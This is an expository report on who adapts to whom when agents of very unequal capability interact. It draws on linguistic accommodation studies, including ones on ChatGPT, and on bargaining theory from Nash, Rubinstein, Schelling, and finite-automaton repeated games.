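# Bargaining and mutual adaptation between agents of very unequal capability

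## Background: unequal agents, adaptation and who moves towards whom

When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, each tends to adjust to the other, and in time they settle on terms, habits or a common way of doing things. Often one of them does most of the adjusting. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) measured such adjustment in oral arguments before the United States Supreme Court, using 50,389 exchanges between lawyers and Justices from 204 cases. It tracked function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, which speakers choose with little conscious thought. Lawyers echoed the Justices' function words significantly more than Justices echoed the lawyers'. Lawyers also echoed the Chief Justice more than the other Justices, and they echoed Justices who ended up voting against their side more than those who voted for it.

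One side may also do nearly all the moving on matters more important than a preposition, such as a price, a division of work or a belief about the facts. The general question is what decides who moves when one agent is far more capable than the other, and under what conditions the less capable agent still keeps a real share in the outcome. In this report, "the stronger party" means the more capable agent and "the weaker party" means the less capable one. One-directional convergence means that the two end up alike, or in agreement, because the weaker party did nearly all the moving.

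### Stronger in what respect?

The lawyers may be as clever as the Justices, but they don't have a vote. One agent can be stronger than another in at least five respects, so calling it "stronger" means little without specifying which.

One way agents can be unequal is in their resources and alternatives. A party's disagreement point is what it gets if the two reach no agreement, and its outside option is what it can get by leaving and dealing with someone else. A party for which both are poor depends on the other party. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues follow sociology in treating dependence as a source of power separate from rank, and their evidence is the hostile Justices. Every Justice outranks the lawyer, but the lawyer needs most from those who lean towards the other side.

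Patience is the ability to wait without losing much. A tenant who must move out by Friday can't wait as long for a better offer as a landlord with a year's rent in the bank. Information is knowing something the other party doesn't, such as the condition of a used car.

Computation and foresight determine how many options a party can work through, and how far ahead, given what it knows. Economic theory long assumed an agent who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can solve whatever optimization problem results. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed replacing this agent with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. He called this bounded rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces how the idea developed. When two agents are unequal, both have these limits, but one party's are much tighter.

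Finally, speed of learning is how quickly a party revises its behaviour after seeing results. Of the candidates, it is the least clearly an advantage, although it sounds like one.

An agent often has one of these strengths but lacks another. A trading firm with the fastest computers in the market may run out of cash. Language models are a more systematic example. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) applied the Supreme Court type of measurement to real conversations between people and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). ChatGPT has read more than any of its users and writes faster, yet it moved about twice as far towards the user's function words as the user moved towards its own (0.068 against 0.035 in English, on a scale explained below). For nouns the ratio was three to one. Users moved about as much as people do when they talk to each other. ChatGPT may have moved more partly because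 OpenAI trained it to please the people it talks to, though Blevins did not try to isolate the effect of that training. The imbalance mostly disappears when language models play both parts, such as a school principal and a teacher. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that in most models both sides coordinate strongly, with no significant gap between high and low status.

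### What converges, and how to tell who moved

Agents can converge on a division of gains, a pattern of behaviour in a repeated game, or shared conventions and judgements, and each kind of convergence needs its own measure.

Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units. The stronger party opens by claiming 90 and the weaker by claiming 60, so their claims exceed the total by 50. They settle on 85 and 15. The stronger party has given up 5 and the weaker 45, so the weaker party made 90 percent of the movement. Opening claims are easy to inflate, however, so a more reliable measure compares the settlement with the disagreement points, which are what each party would have had without a deal. If those were 36 for the stronger party and 14 for the weaker, the deal created a gain of 50 units, of which the stronger party got 49 and the weaker got 1.

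Comparing how each party responds to the other early and late in a repeated game shows whose behaviour has adapted. If the weaker party at first retaliated against every harmful move and now retaliates against none, while the stronger party plays as it always did, the adaptation is one-directional. Payoffs have to be compared separately, because a party can change its behaviour a great deal and earn more as a result.

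With conventions such as word choice, the standard measure asks how much one speaker's use of a feature raises the chance that the other uses it in the very next reply:

coordination of B towards A = P(B's reply has the feature, given that A's remark had it) − P(B's reply has the feature)

If a lawyer uses an article in 60 percent of replies overall, and in 64 percent of replies to remarks containing one, the score is 0.04. The measure is asymmetric by design, so one can compute it in both directions and compare. For numerical judgements psychologists use the weight of advice:

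weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who guesses 200, hears 300 and settles on 240 has moved 0.4 of the way.

Both measures can mislead. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors echoed others less after they became administrators, and others echoed them more. Yet administrators, who hold more power than ordinary editors, echo other people more than ordinary editors do. Future administrators already echoed others more before their promotion, which seems to be part of how they won their elections. Comparing the two groups alone can therefore wrongly suggest that gaining power makes people echo others more.

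Who adapts to whom may also depend on the time scale. Within a conversation, ChatGPT does most of the adapting, but over years people may do most of it. Research reviewed in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in about 740,000 hours of podcasts after its release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) finds a moderate and selective shift of the same kind in unscripted speech, but notes that some of these words were already on the rise, in which case language models amplified an existing change. A chatbot mostly stops echoing a user's style when the conversation ends, whereas a person carries new words into later conversations. Few studies run long enough to detect this. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works and found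 only 11 that look beyond a single episode. The human adapts in 12 of the 50, the AI system in 8, both in 7, and neither in 23.

Moving towards the other party can also be good for the mover. When there is a fact to get right and the other party knows it better, a sensible agent moves. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had people judge the direction of moving dots, see an artificial adviser's answer, and then revise their own. With an adviser 20 percentage points more accurate than they were, people's accuracy rose by 16 points. They moved too little, since copying the adviser outright would have gained them about 6 points more, and an ideal weighing of both answers 12 more. Across all advisers, who were on average as accurate as the participants, people moved 0.36 of the way to the adviser's answer, when giving both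 answers equal weight would have meant moving 0.5.

But people have to guess who knows better. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which pools 129 datasets, found that people moved 32 percent of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37 percent when the descriptions were neutral and 48 percent when they suggested high quality. Such descriptions may be wrong, and Zonca and colleagues likewise found that people gave extra weight to advisers who sounded confident on average, whatever their accuracy.

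When agents follow different conventions, there may be no correct one, and then the agent that adapts takes on a burden without becoming more accurate. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment with 118 Indian and American writers, some of whom got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions tended to name pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. Indian writers took more of their text from the model than Americans did (0.53 against 0.42), had to edit its suggestions in more of their tasks, and gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

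### A model with two rates

The simplest model of all this has two agents on a line, at positions x1 and x2. At every step each closes a fixed fraction of the gap between them, agent 1 a fraction a and agent 2 a fraction b:

new x1 = x1 + a(x2 − x1)

new x2 = x2 + b(x1 − x2)

Multiply the first line by b and the second by a, and add them. The two terms with the gap in them are ab(x2 − x1) and ab(x1 − x2), and they cancel. So b·x1 + a·x2 is the same after the step as before it, and stays the same for ever. The gap itself shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b at each step, so if a + b lies between 0 and 2 the agents end up at a common point m. There b·m + a·m must equal the original b·x1 + a·x2, which gives

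m = (b·x1 + a·x2) / (a + b)

If the stronger party starts at 0 and the weaker at 100, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.09, they stand at 1 and 91 after one step and at 1.9 and 82.9 after two. They meet at (0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 100) / 0.10 = 10, so the weaker party covers 90 percent of the distance. Doubling both rates would bring them together sooner but at the same place, because only the ratio of the rates determines where they meet.

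This is the two-agent case of a model that the psychologist John French devised to describe social power (*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, 2017). The statistician Morris DeGroot later generalized it. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) sets out the version for any number of agents. If every agent is connected to every other, directly or through others, and the averaging doesn't repeat in a fixed cycle, the group reaches a consensus that is a weighted average of the starting positions. An agent's weight in that average is its social influence. With two agents, the stronger party's weight is b / (a + b), here 0.9, so its influence grows with the other party's readiness to move.

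Musicians behave roughly this way. In *Optimal feedback correction in string quartet synchronization*, Wing, Endo and colleagues (2014) recorded two professional quartets and estimated what fraction of each timing gap every player corrected on the next note. In one quartet, the first violinist corrected 0.113 and the others 0.208 on average. In the other, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.231 and 0.226. The fit is loose, since the model accounts for about a third of the variance in the timing gaps in one quartet and a seventh in the other. The first violinist who corrected less was also no more capable than her colleagues, but she was playing the melody.

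The arithmetic leaves out nearly everything that makes the question hard, including the parties' goals. If the positions are estimates of some quantity, with independent errors, and the stronger party's error variance is a ninth of the weaker's, then 10 is the best estimate the two could form together, and the weaker party loses nothing by moving to it. But if the positions are prices, the same move costs the weaker party 90.

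The example also leaves out strategy. If the stronger party had pretended to start at −20, the meeting point would have dropped by 18, whereas the weaker party would have raised it by only 2 by pretending to start at 120. Real rates of adjustment can also change. In *Reciprocity of social influence* (2018), Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring found that people move further towards a partner who has moved towards them, but not when they believe the partner is a computer. However, in *Phase correction in violin ensemble performance* (2026), nine amateur violinists did not correct their timing more strongly when their partner was a recording, which cannot adjust to anyone, although Li, Ward and colleagues had expected them to. The violinists often couldn't tell that it was a recording.

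The model's agents also lack foresight. An agent who understood the formula would set its own rate to zero and wait. The model takes the rates as given, so it cannot explain why the stronger party would have the lower rate.

### Games, best responses and learning rules

Game theory represents agents' goals as payoffs. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

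The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and a player's payoffs are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting is the best response to both cooperation (5 beats 3) and defection (1 beats 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round. Each player then gets 1, instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

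Repeating the game changes this, because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, and that a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as one now. Cooperating throughout is then worth 3 / (1 − δ), while defecting at once is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is one half or more, so a less patient player will defect. Many other patterns can also be equilibria of the repeated game, some much better for one side, and which one the players will reach can't be predicted from the equilibrium concept alone.

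A smaller game shows the same gap. Two firms must each choose a file format. If both use the stronger firm's format, the stronger firm earns 2 and the weaker firm earns 1. If both use the weaker firm's format, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose different formats, both earn 0. Either match is a Nash equilibrium. Who adapts depends on which firm is the leader, the one that chooses knowing that the other will respond. Once the leader has fixed its format, the follower's best response is to give up its own.

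Real agents often reach an equilibrium by trial and error, if they reach one at all. A learning rule determines an agent's next action from its past experience. One of the simplest is to play a best response to whatever the other party did last time. Golub shows that in a game where agents choose how much effort to put into a joint project, this rule leads to the Nash equilibrium as long as their effects on each other are not too strong. In the format game, it can fail. Two firms that start with different formats and switch at the same moment will swap formats for ever. If one firm reviews its choice daily and the other yearly, the daily reviewer will almost certainly switch first. The slow firm then has no reason to move, whereas in other games the quicker learner has the advantage.

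## How bargaining theory divides the gains between unequal parties

The two firms with different file formats could also negotiate. The firm whose format is adopted could pay the other to switch, and many different payments would leave both better off than staying incompatible. Nash equilibrium does not single out one of them. For years economists attributed the outcome to "bargaining ability" without explaining that ability, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*.

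### Nash's solution and its weighted form

John Nash proposed an answer that is separate from the equilibrium named after him. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational people who know each other's tastes and have equal bargaining skill. A number called utility measures how much each of them values a deal, or a gamble between deals, and having no deal counts as zero. Nash then required four things of the outcome:

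- No other available deal is better for both.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Removing deals they would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.
- The units of utility don't matter, so doubling all of one person's numbers leaves the deal the same.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains. The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that each person gains 1 from that deal, which makes the largest possible product 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some gamble between it and the first deal would have a product above 1. All the deals therefore fit inside a symmetric region bounded by the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in that region were available, the first two conditions would select the deal that gives 1 to each person.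 By the third condition, that deal is still the choice when only the real deals are available.

In Nash's example, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, and no other swap gives a higher product of the two gains than 60. When the parties can use money, and an extra unit of it is always worth the same to them, both make the same profit over their disagreement payoffs.

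For unequal parties, equal bargaining skill is the assumption to drop. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, credits the weighted version to Kalai (1977). If S and W are what the stronger and the weaker party end up with, d_S and d_W are their disagreement payoffs, and p is the stronger party's weight, the parties choose the deal that maximizes

(S − d_S)^p × (W − d_W)^(1 − p)

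With money the two gains then stand in the ratio p to 1 − p, so the weaker party gets

W = d_W + (1 − p)(total − d_S − d_W)

Suppose the total is 100, the disagreement payoffs are d_S = 40 for the stronger party and d_W = 10 for the weaker, and the stronger party's share of the gain is p = 0.8. The deal creates a gain of 50, and the weaker party gets 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20. With equal weights it would get 35. If its disagreement payoff rises to 30, the gain shrinks to 30, but the weaker party gets 30 + 0.2 × 30 = 36. It keeps 16 of the extra 20, and in general a fraction p of any such improvement. A better disagreement payoff is therefore worth most to a party with little bargaining power.

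The weight p describes inequality but doesn't explain it, since the value of 0.98 is calculated from the earlier settlement of 85 and 15. Shares can be unequal even without a special weight, because Nash's gains are utilities, and someone who badly needs money values the first few units far more than later ones. Suppose the weaker party's utility is the square root of the money it gains, while the stronger party's is the money itself. With equal weights, they split a gain of 50 into about 33 for the stronger party and 17 for the weaker, who is more afraid of ending up with nothing. Savings would help the weaker party by raising its disagreement payoff and reducing that fear.

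### Threats and the no-interaction baseline

Nash's first model covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes the extended model as a two-stage game. First, each party independently chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats determine the disagreement payoffs. Then the parties receive the Nash solution calculated from those payoffs. They always agree, so neither carries out its threat, but the threats still affect the terms of the agreement.

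With weights and money, the stronger party's final payoff is p × total + (1 − p) × d_S − p × d_W. It gains from making a threat whenever p times the harm to the weaker party exceeds (1 − p) times the cost to itself. Suppose the weaker party would have 30 without a deal, but only 10 if the stronger party carried out a threat to block its only road to market. If blocking the road costs the stronger party nothing, the weaker party's settlement drops from 36 to 20. In the model, the stronger party would gain from the threat even if carrying it out cost 79. This result depends on the assumption that threats are binding, since hardly anyone would believe a threat to lose 79 in order to inflict a loss of 20.

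Suppose also that the weaker party had 30 before the two met, its no-interaction baseline. The settlement of 20 leaves it 10 worse off than if they had never met, even though both parties accepted the deal, nobody used force and no gains were wasted. Mohseni, who writes about relations between humans and far more capable AI systems, stresses this gap. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, and the theory doesn't require that point to match what the party had before.

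Long relationships can make threats more believable. In Abreu and Pearce's model, the parties affect each other's payoffs while they negotiate and can sign an enforceable contract at any time. Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed plan whatever the other does. A rational party can imitate such a type by demanding its payoff from Nash's threat game, refusing anything less and carrying out its threat until the other gives in. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, this plan guarantees the rational party almost exactly that payoff.

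A weaker party that faces threats can retaliate or protect itself. If p, the stronger party's share of the gains, is 0.8, being able to do another 10 of harm to the stronger party raises the weaker party's settlement by only 2, while preventing 10 of the harm it faces itself raises its settlement by 8. Protection such as a second road to market would therefore help the weaker party far more than an equally large threat of its own.

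### Patience and the order of offers

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein published a model that explains where bargaining power might come from. Two parties divide one unit of money. Party 1 proposes a split, and party 2 either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round. They can alternate offers indefinitely. Both discount later payoffs, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but their discount factors, δ1 and δ2, may differ. The more patient party has the higher discount factor.

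Rubinstein also required threats to be credible, meaning that a party would want to carry them out when the time came. Without this requirement, any split can be an equilibrium. For example, if one party is certain to hold out for 90 percent, the other can do no better than take the remaining 10.

Let x be the share that party 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that party 2 keeps when it proposes. If party 2 refuses an offer, it can get y one round later, which is worth δ2·y to it now. Party 1 therefore offers exactly that much:

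1 − x = δ2·y

By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ1·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1·δ2)

Avner Shaked and John Sutton later found a short proof that no other credible equilibrium exists. They took the best and worst payoffs a party could get in any such equilibrium and showed that the two are equal.

If the stronger party has a discount factor of 0.99, the weaker party has one of 0.90, and the stronger party proposes first, it gets 0.10 / 0.109, or about 92 percent of the gains. The weaker party accepts the remaining 8 percent at once. Letting the weaker party propose first would raise its share only to 9 percent. The split depends on how much each party would lose by waiting, even though neither waits in equilibrium.

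As the time between offers shrinks toward zero, it stops mattering who makes the first offer. The stronger party's share approaches r2 / (r1 + r2), where r1 and r2 are the rates at which the stronger and the weaker party discount the future. This is the weighted Nash solution with p equal to that fraction. It also has the same form as the two-rate model of adjustment, with impatience in place of readiness to move. In Rubinstein's model, then, impatience is one reason the weaker party might be the one that moves.

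Agreement can also be urgent because the talks might collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that models based on impatience and models based on the risk of breakdown both lead to the Nash solution, if each uses the right disagreement point. The risk of breakdown tends to even out bargaining power, because patient and impatient parties both face it. If every refusal carries a 10 percent chance that some outside event ends the talks and leaves both with nothing, the effective discount factors fall to 0.891 and 0.81, and the patient proposer's share drops from 92 to 68 percent.

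The exact split depends heavily on the set-up. Binmore and colleagues discuss a version in which each round costs a party a fixed sum, such as a lawyer's daily fee. If the party with the lower cost proposes first, it takes everything, however small the difference in costs. If the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both have the same discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium.

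People don't follow the formula closely either. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome. Players adjusted their opening proposals in response to earlier agreements and tended to refuse unfair offers. Patience seems to matter a great deal when language models bargain, at least when their instructions specify it. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that the discount factors in the models' instructions accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how they divided the gains.

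If the weaker party raises its discount factor from 0.90 to 0.95, its share almost doubles, from 8 to 16 percent. A strike fund or a loan could make this possible, as could an agent with more time to spare, if the other side knows the agent is patient.

### When an alternative elsewhere matters

In this kind of bargaining, having an alternative often doesn't change what a party gets. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton studied what happens when a party can leave for a fixed payoff elsewhere, called an outside option, just after refusing an offer. Suppose two equally patient parties would otherwise split 100 equally, and the weaker one has an outside option worth 30. Its threat to leave isn't credible because it can get 50 by staying, so the stronger party ignores the threat. If the outside option is worth 60, the threat is credible, and the stronger party gives the weaker one 60, just enough to keep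 it from leaving.

This result is known as the outside-option principle. A disagreement payoff works differently, because the party gets it in addition to its share of the gain. With equal bargaining power, and a stronger party that gets nothing without a deal, the weaker party ends up with these amounts:

| Value of the alternative | If it is an outside option | If it is the disagreement payoff |
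|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |

Applying the principle requires knowing what kind of alternative a party has. Binmore and colleagues set the disagreement point at what each party gets during the dispute if impatience drives them to agree, and at what each gets after talks break down if the risk of a breakdown does. During a strike, strike pay is part of the workers' disagreement payoff, whereas a job with another employer only sets a minimum for the settlement. Economists who model wage talks have commonly used the other job as the disagreement point, which overstates how much a mediocre alternative helps.

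For a party with very little bargaining power, however, even a mediocre alternative may be better than the deal on offer. The impatient party in Rubinstein's model gets about 8 out of 100, but an outside option worth 30 would raise its share to 30, no matter how patient the stronger party is.

The principle depends on who can leave and when. Shaked found that if a party can also leave just after the other has refused its offer, as when someone hangs up the telephone, there are several equilibria. Threatening that "this is my final offer" works in only some of them.

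An alternative may also be another negotiation, whose value is not fixed. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) studies a seller with one item and two possible buyers. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the first buyer and 60 to the second. When everyone is very patient, the outside option principle predicts that the first buyer gets the item for 60, since the seller could get nearly that much from the second. If the item were worth only 40 to the second buyer, the price would be 50, as if that buyer did not exist.

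But Abreu and Manea also found equilibria with every price from 50 to 100. The low prices arise when the seller almost always goes back to the buyer it last failed to agree with. A buyer then risks little by refusing, and the two buyers hardly compete. Oddly, the seller's freedom to choose whom to approach helps make these low prices possible. If chance picks the buyer in each round, the price can't fall below 55 when everyone is very patient.

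A seller in the weaker position therefore needs a second buyer who expects to lose the sale by refusing a reasonable price. Competition can also favour the stronger party. Mohseni shows that if the stronger party can get what it needs from any of several identical suppliers, each supplier receives only its disagreement payoff. Suppliers can avoid being played off against one another by negotiating together.

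### What the stronger party doesn't know

All these models assume that each party knows what the other would accept. Suppose the stronger party is a seller whose goods cost it nothing, and it can make one final offer to the weaker party, a buyer. If the seller knows the goods are worth 70 to the buyer, it can charge just under 70 and take almost all of the gain from the trade.

Suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's value is somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. At a price P it sells with probability 1 − P/100, so its expected income is P × (1 − P/100), which is highest at a price of 50. A buyer who values the goods at 70 then keeps 20, a gain economists call an information rent. Across all buyers the rent averages 12.5, and the seller earns an average of 25, half of what it would earn if it knew every buyer's value. Another 12.5 is lost because buyers with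 values below 50 don't buy, even though supplying them would cost nothing.

The seller does worse still if it can't make its offer final. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) describes models where only the uninformed seller makes offers. The seller starts with a high price and lowers it after each refusal. Buyers with high values buy early, and the others show by waiting that their values are lower. But buyers who expect the price to fall are less willing to pay the first one. With two rounds and a discount factor of 0.9 for both sides, the seller's best prices are 46.5 and then 42.3. It earns 23.3, and the buyer's average gain rises to 15.1.

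An extra option can hurt the seller in a similar way. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, considers a seller who can break off talks and sell on the open market. That option can make it harder for a low-value buyer to prove by delaying that its value is low. In the resulting equilibrium, high-value buyers no longer all accept immediately, and the seller is worse off than without the option.

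A more capable seller may be able to infer the most a buyer would pay, for instance from past purchases. If it learns the exact amount, it can charge each buyer that price. No mutually beneficial sale is then lost, but the buyers' average gain is zero. Less precise knowledge can leave buyers better off. Suppose the seller can tell only whether the most a buyer would pay is above or below 50. It charges the upper group 50 and the lower group 25, so more people buy, and buyers' average gain rises from 12.5 to 15.6. If the seller can tell which quarter of the range the amount falls in, the average gain drops to 10.2.

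When each side has private information, the two can miss deals that would help both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the buyer's and seller's values are independent, and neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy brings about every worthwhile trade. Ausubel and colleagues give an example in which each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the best possible procedure captures 84 percent of the possible gains. The two sides can reach that figure by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Under this procedure, a seller with a value of 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer with a value of 60 offers about 48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 20.

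The weaker party can protect its information rent by hiding its limit. This is harder in a long relationship because every price it accepts reveals something about what it can pay, so it may sometimes be worth refusing a price it could afford. If there are other traders, it can also move to a larger market. Ausubel and colleagues report that in a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, doubling both roughly halves how much traders misstate their values and cuts the resulting waste to about a quarter.

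## Commitment, and when limited reasoning is an advantage

A buyer who can't hide the most they would pay may still be able to change it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer, which the seller knows. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that they will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000, more than the house is worth to them. The seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house.

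Weakness can commit a bargainer just as the bet does. A purchasing agent who has no authority to pay more than $16,000, and whose board won't meet again for months, is in as strong a position as the buyer who made the bet. Schelling adds that a government unable to collect taxes may receive aid that other countries would refuse if it could collect them.

In a simple version of this situation, two parties claim shares of 100 units at the same moment, and each can claim either 80 or 20. If the claims add up to more than 100, both get nothing. The weaker party's payoff comes first in each cell:

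| | Stronger party claims 80 | Stronger party claims 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker party claims 80 | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| Weaker party claims 20 | 20, 80 | 20, 20 |

If the weaker party can't claim any amount other than 80, the stronger party's best response is to claim 20. More foresight doesn't help the stronger party, since 20 is still better than nothing.

This works only if the stronger party knows about the commitment. If it doesn't know that the weaker party is unable to claim 20, it may claim 80 too. It must also believe the commitment, and announcing a limit doesn't change what a buyer would do if the seller refused. The weaker party must also commit first, because whoever commits second can only choose between giving in and a stalemate. Finally, the commitment must be hard to undo. The seller of the house could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that the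 house will otherwise sell for $16,000 and the bet will pay nothing. Bets with many people would be harder to buy out.

### A simple machine against an unrestricted player

Limited computing power can also act as a commitment. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) describes a game in which two players each see a large number and can earn 1 by splitting it into its prime factors. If only one player does so, the other earns 3. If neither does, both lose 10. When only one player has a computer powerful enough to factor the number, that player has to do it to avoid losing 10, and the other earns 3. With an equally powerful computer, the second player might end up factoring the number and earning 1, so that player has a reason to refuse the computer even as a gift.

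Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, found a similar advantage in repeated games and called it the tyranny of the weak. Their weaker player can use only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. A machine that copies the other player's last move, for instance, needs two states. The stronger player can use any strategy, however much memory or calculation it takes. Both players care about their average payoff over an endless series of rounds.

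The machine must also be connected, meaning that the stronger player can move it from any state to any other through some sequence of moves. A machine that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever isn't connected. Until somebody defects, it looks the same as a machine that always cooperates. Defecting is the best move against the machine that always cooperates but does very badly against the other, so no single strategy is best against both. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call strategies that punish an early move forever "vengeful".

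Against a connected machine, no experiment does the stronger player lasting damage. The stronger player can try sequences of moves until it works out how the machine responds, then repeat the cycle of moves that earns it the most. It can't be sure how many states the machine has, so it keeps testing longer sequences, but more and more rarely, so that the payoff lost to testing disappears from the long-run average. This strategy is dominant, meaning that no other strategy earns more on average, whichever connected machine the weaker player uses.

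But having a dominant strategy makes the stronger player predictable. The weaker player can expect it to find the best response to any machine, and can choose a machine whose best response suits the weaker player. Gilboa and Samet describe this as blackmail. The following four-state machine does it in the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects):

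| State | Machine's move | Next state if the stronger player cooperates | Next state if the stronger player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Defect | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Defect | 3 | 4 |

If the stronger player always cooperates, the machine alternates between states 1 and 2. The stronger player gets 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5, while the weaker player gets 3 and 5, an average of 4. If the stronger player defects in state 1, it gets 5, but must then cooperate for three rounds at 0 to return the machine to state 1, so its average is 1.25. If it always defects, it averages 1. Mixtures of these plans also earn less than 1.5, so the stronger player does best by always cooperating. The weaker player then gets more than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated. With a larger machine, the weaker player could raise its average towards 4.33, at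 which point the stronger player would do just as well by always defecting.

In this game the weaker player is the leader and the stronger player is the follower. The weaker player gains because its behaviour is fixed, but someone clever, such as a designer or an owner, still has to choose the machine. The gain also depends on the stronger player taking the machine as given. If the stronger player could first commit to defecting against any machine that demanded more than an equal share, the weaker player would do better to choose a fairer one. Research on extortion has found that fixed behaviour can also be a defence, because an extortioner facing an "unbending" strategy profits most by offering an even split.

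The weaker player's machine should also be easy to figure out, so that the stronger player can adapt to it within a reasonable time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until the other player happens to make a secret sequence of moves. With 21 states, it can store a sequence of 20 moves, and for any strategy the stronger player might use, there is a sequence that the strategy won't produce in the first million rounds.

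### Why the result reverses in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the stronger player wins 1 from the weaker if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. A finite automaton that can't randomize eventually becomes predictable, and from then on the stronger player wins every round. Gilboa and Samet proved that in any repeated zero-sum game the unrestricted player can push the automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, the most it can guarantee itself. This holds even for automata that aren't connected. In matching pennies, that level is a loss of 1 per round for a player who can't randomize.

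Fortnow and Whang's comparison of the two games suggests why the results differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stronger player can earn up to 5 in a round if the machine cooperates but only 1 if it defects, so the machine can reward and punish. In matching pennies, the stronger player can earn 1 whichever side the machine shows, so the machine has nothing to offer or withhold, and being predictable only makes it easier to beat. Similarly, Seeman proved that in two-player games where the payoffs always add up to the same total, a smaller penalty for computation, or any other improvement in a player's own payoffs, never leaves that player worse off in equilibrium.

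The gap in ability must be very large for the weaker player to do this badly. Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) studies zero-sum games in which both players use automata. Even if one player's machine has the square of the number of states in the other's, its advantage disappears as both machines grow. In matching pennies, both players' average payoffs then approach zero. The player with the smaller machine can choose it at random from a large set, and the other player's machine is too small to identify it. In matching pennies, the weaker player could also protect itself against any opponent by tossing a fair coin in every round.

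### Reputation and patience

The stronger player in Gilboa and Samet's game can find out what the machine does. More often, a party has to guess whether the other side really won't concede, and then a reputation for firmness can be very valuable. Schelling pointed out that a union negotiating with many employers can stake its reputation on not giving in, whereas an employer with one plant and one union can't.

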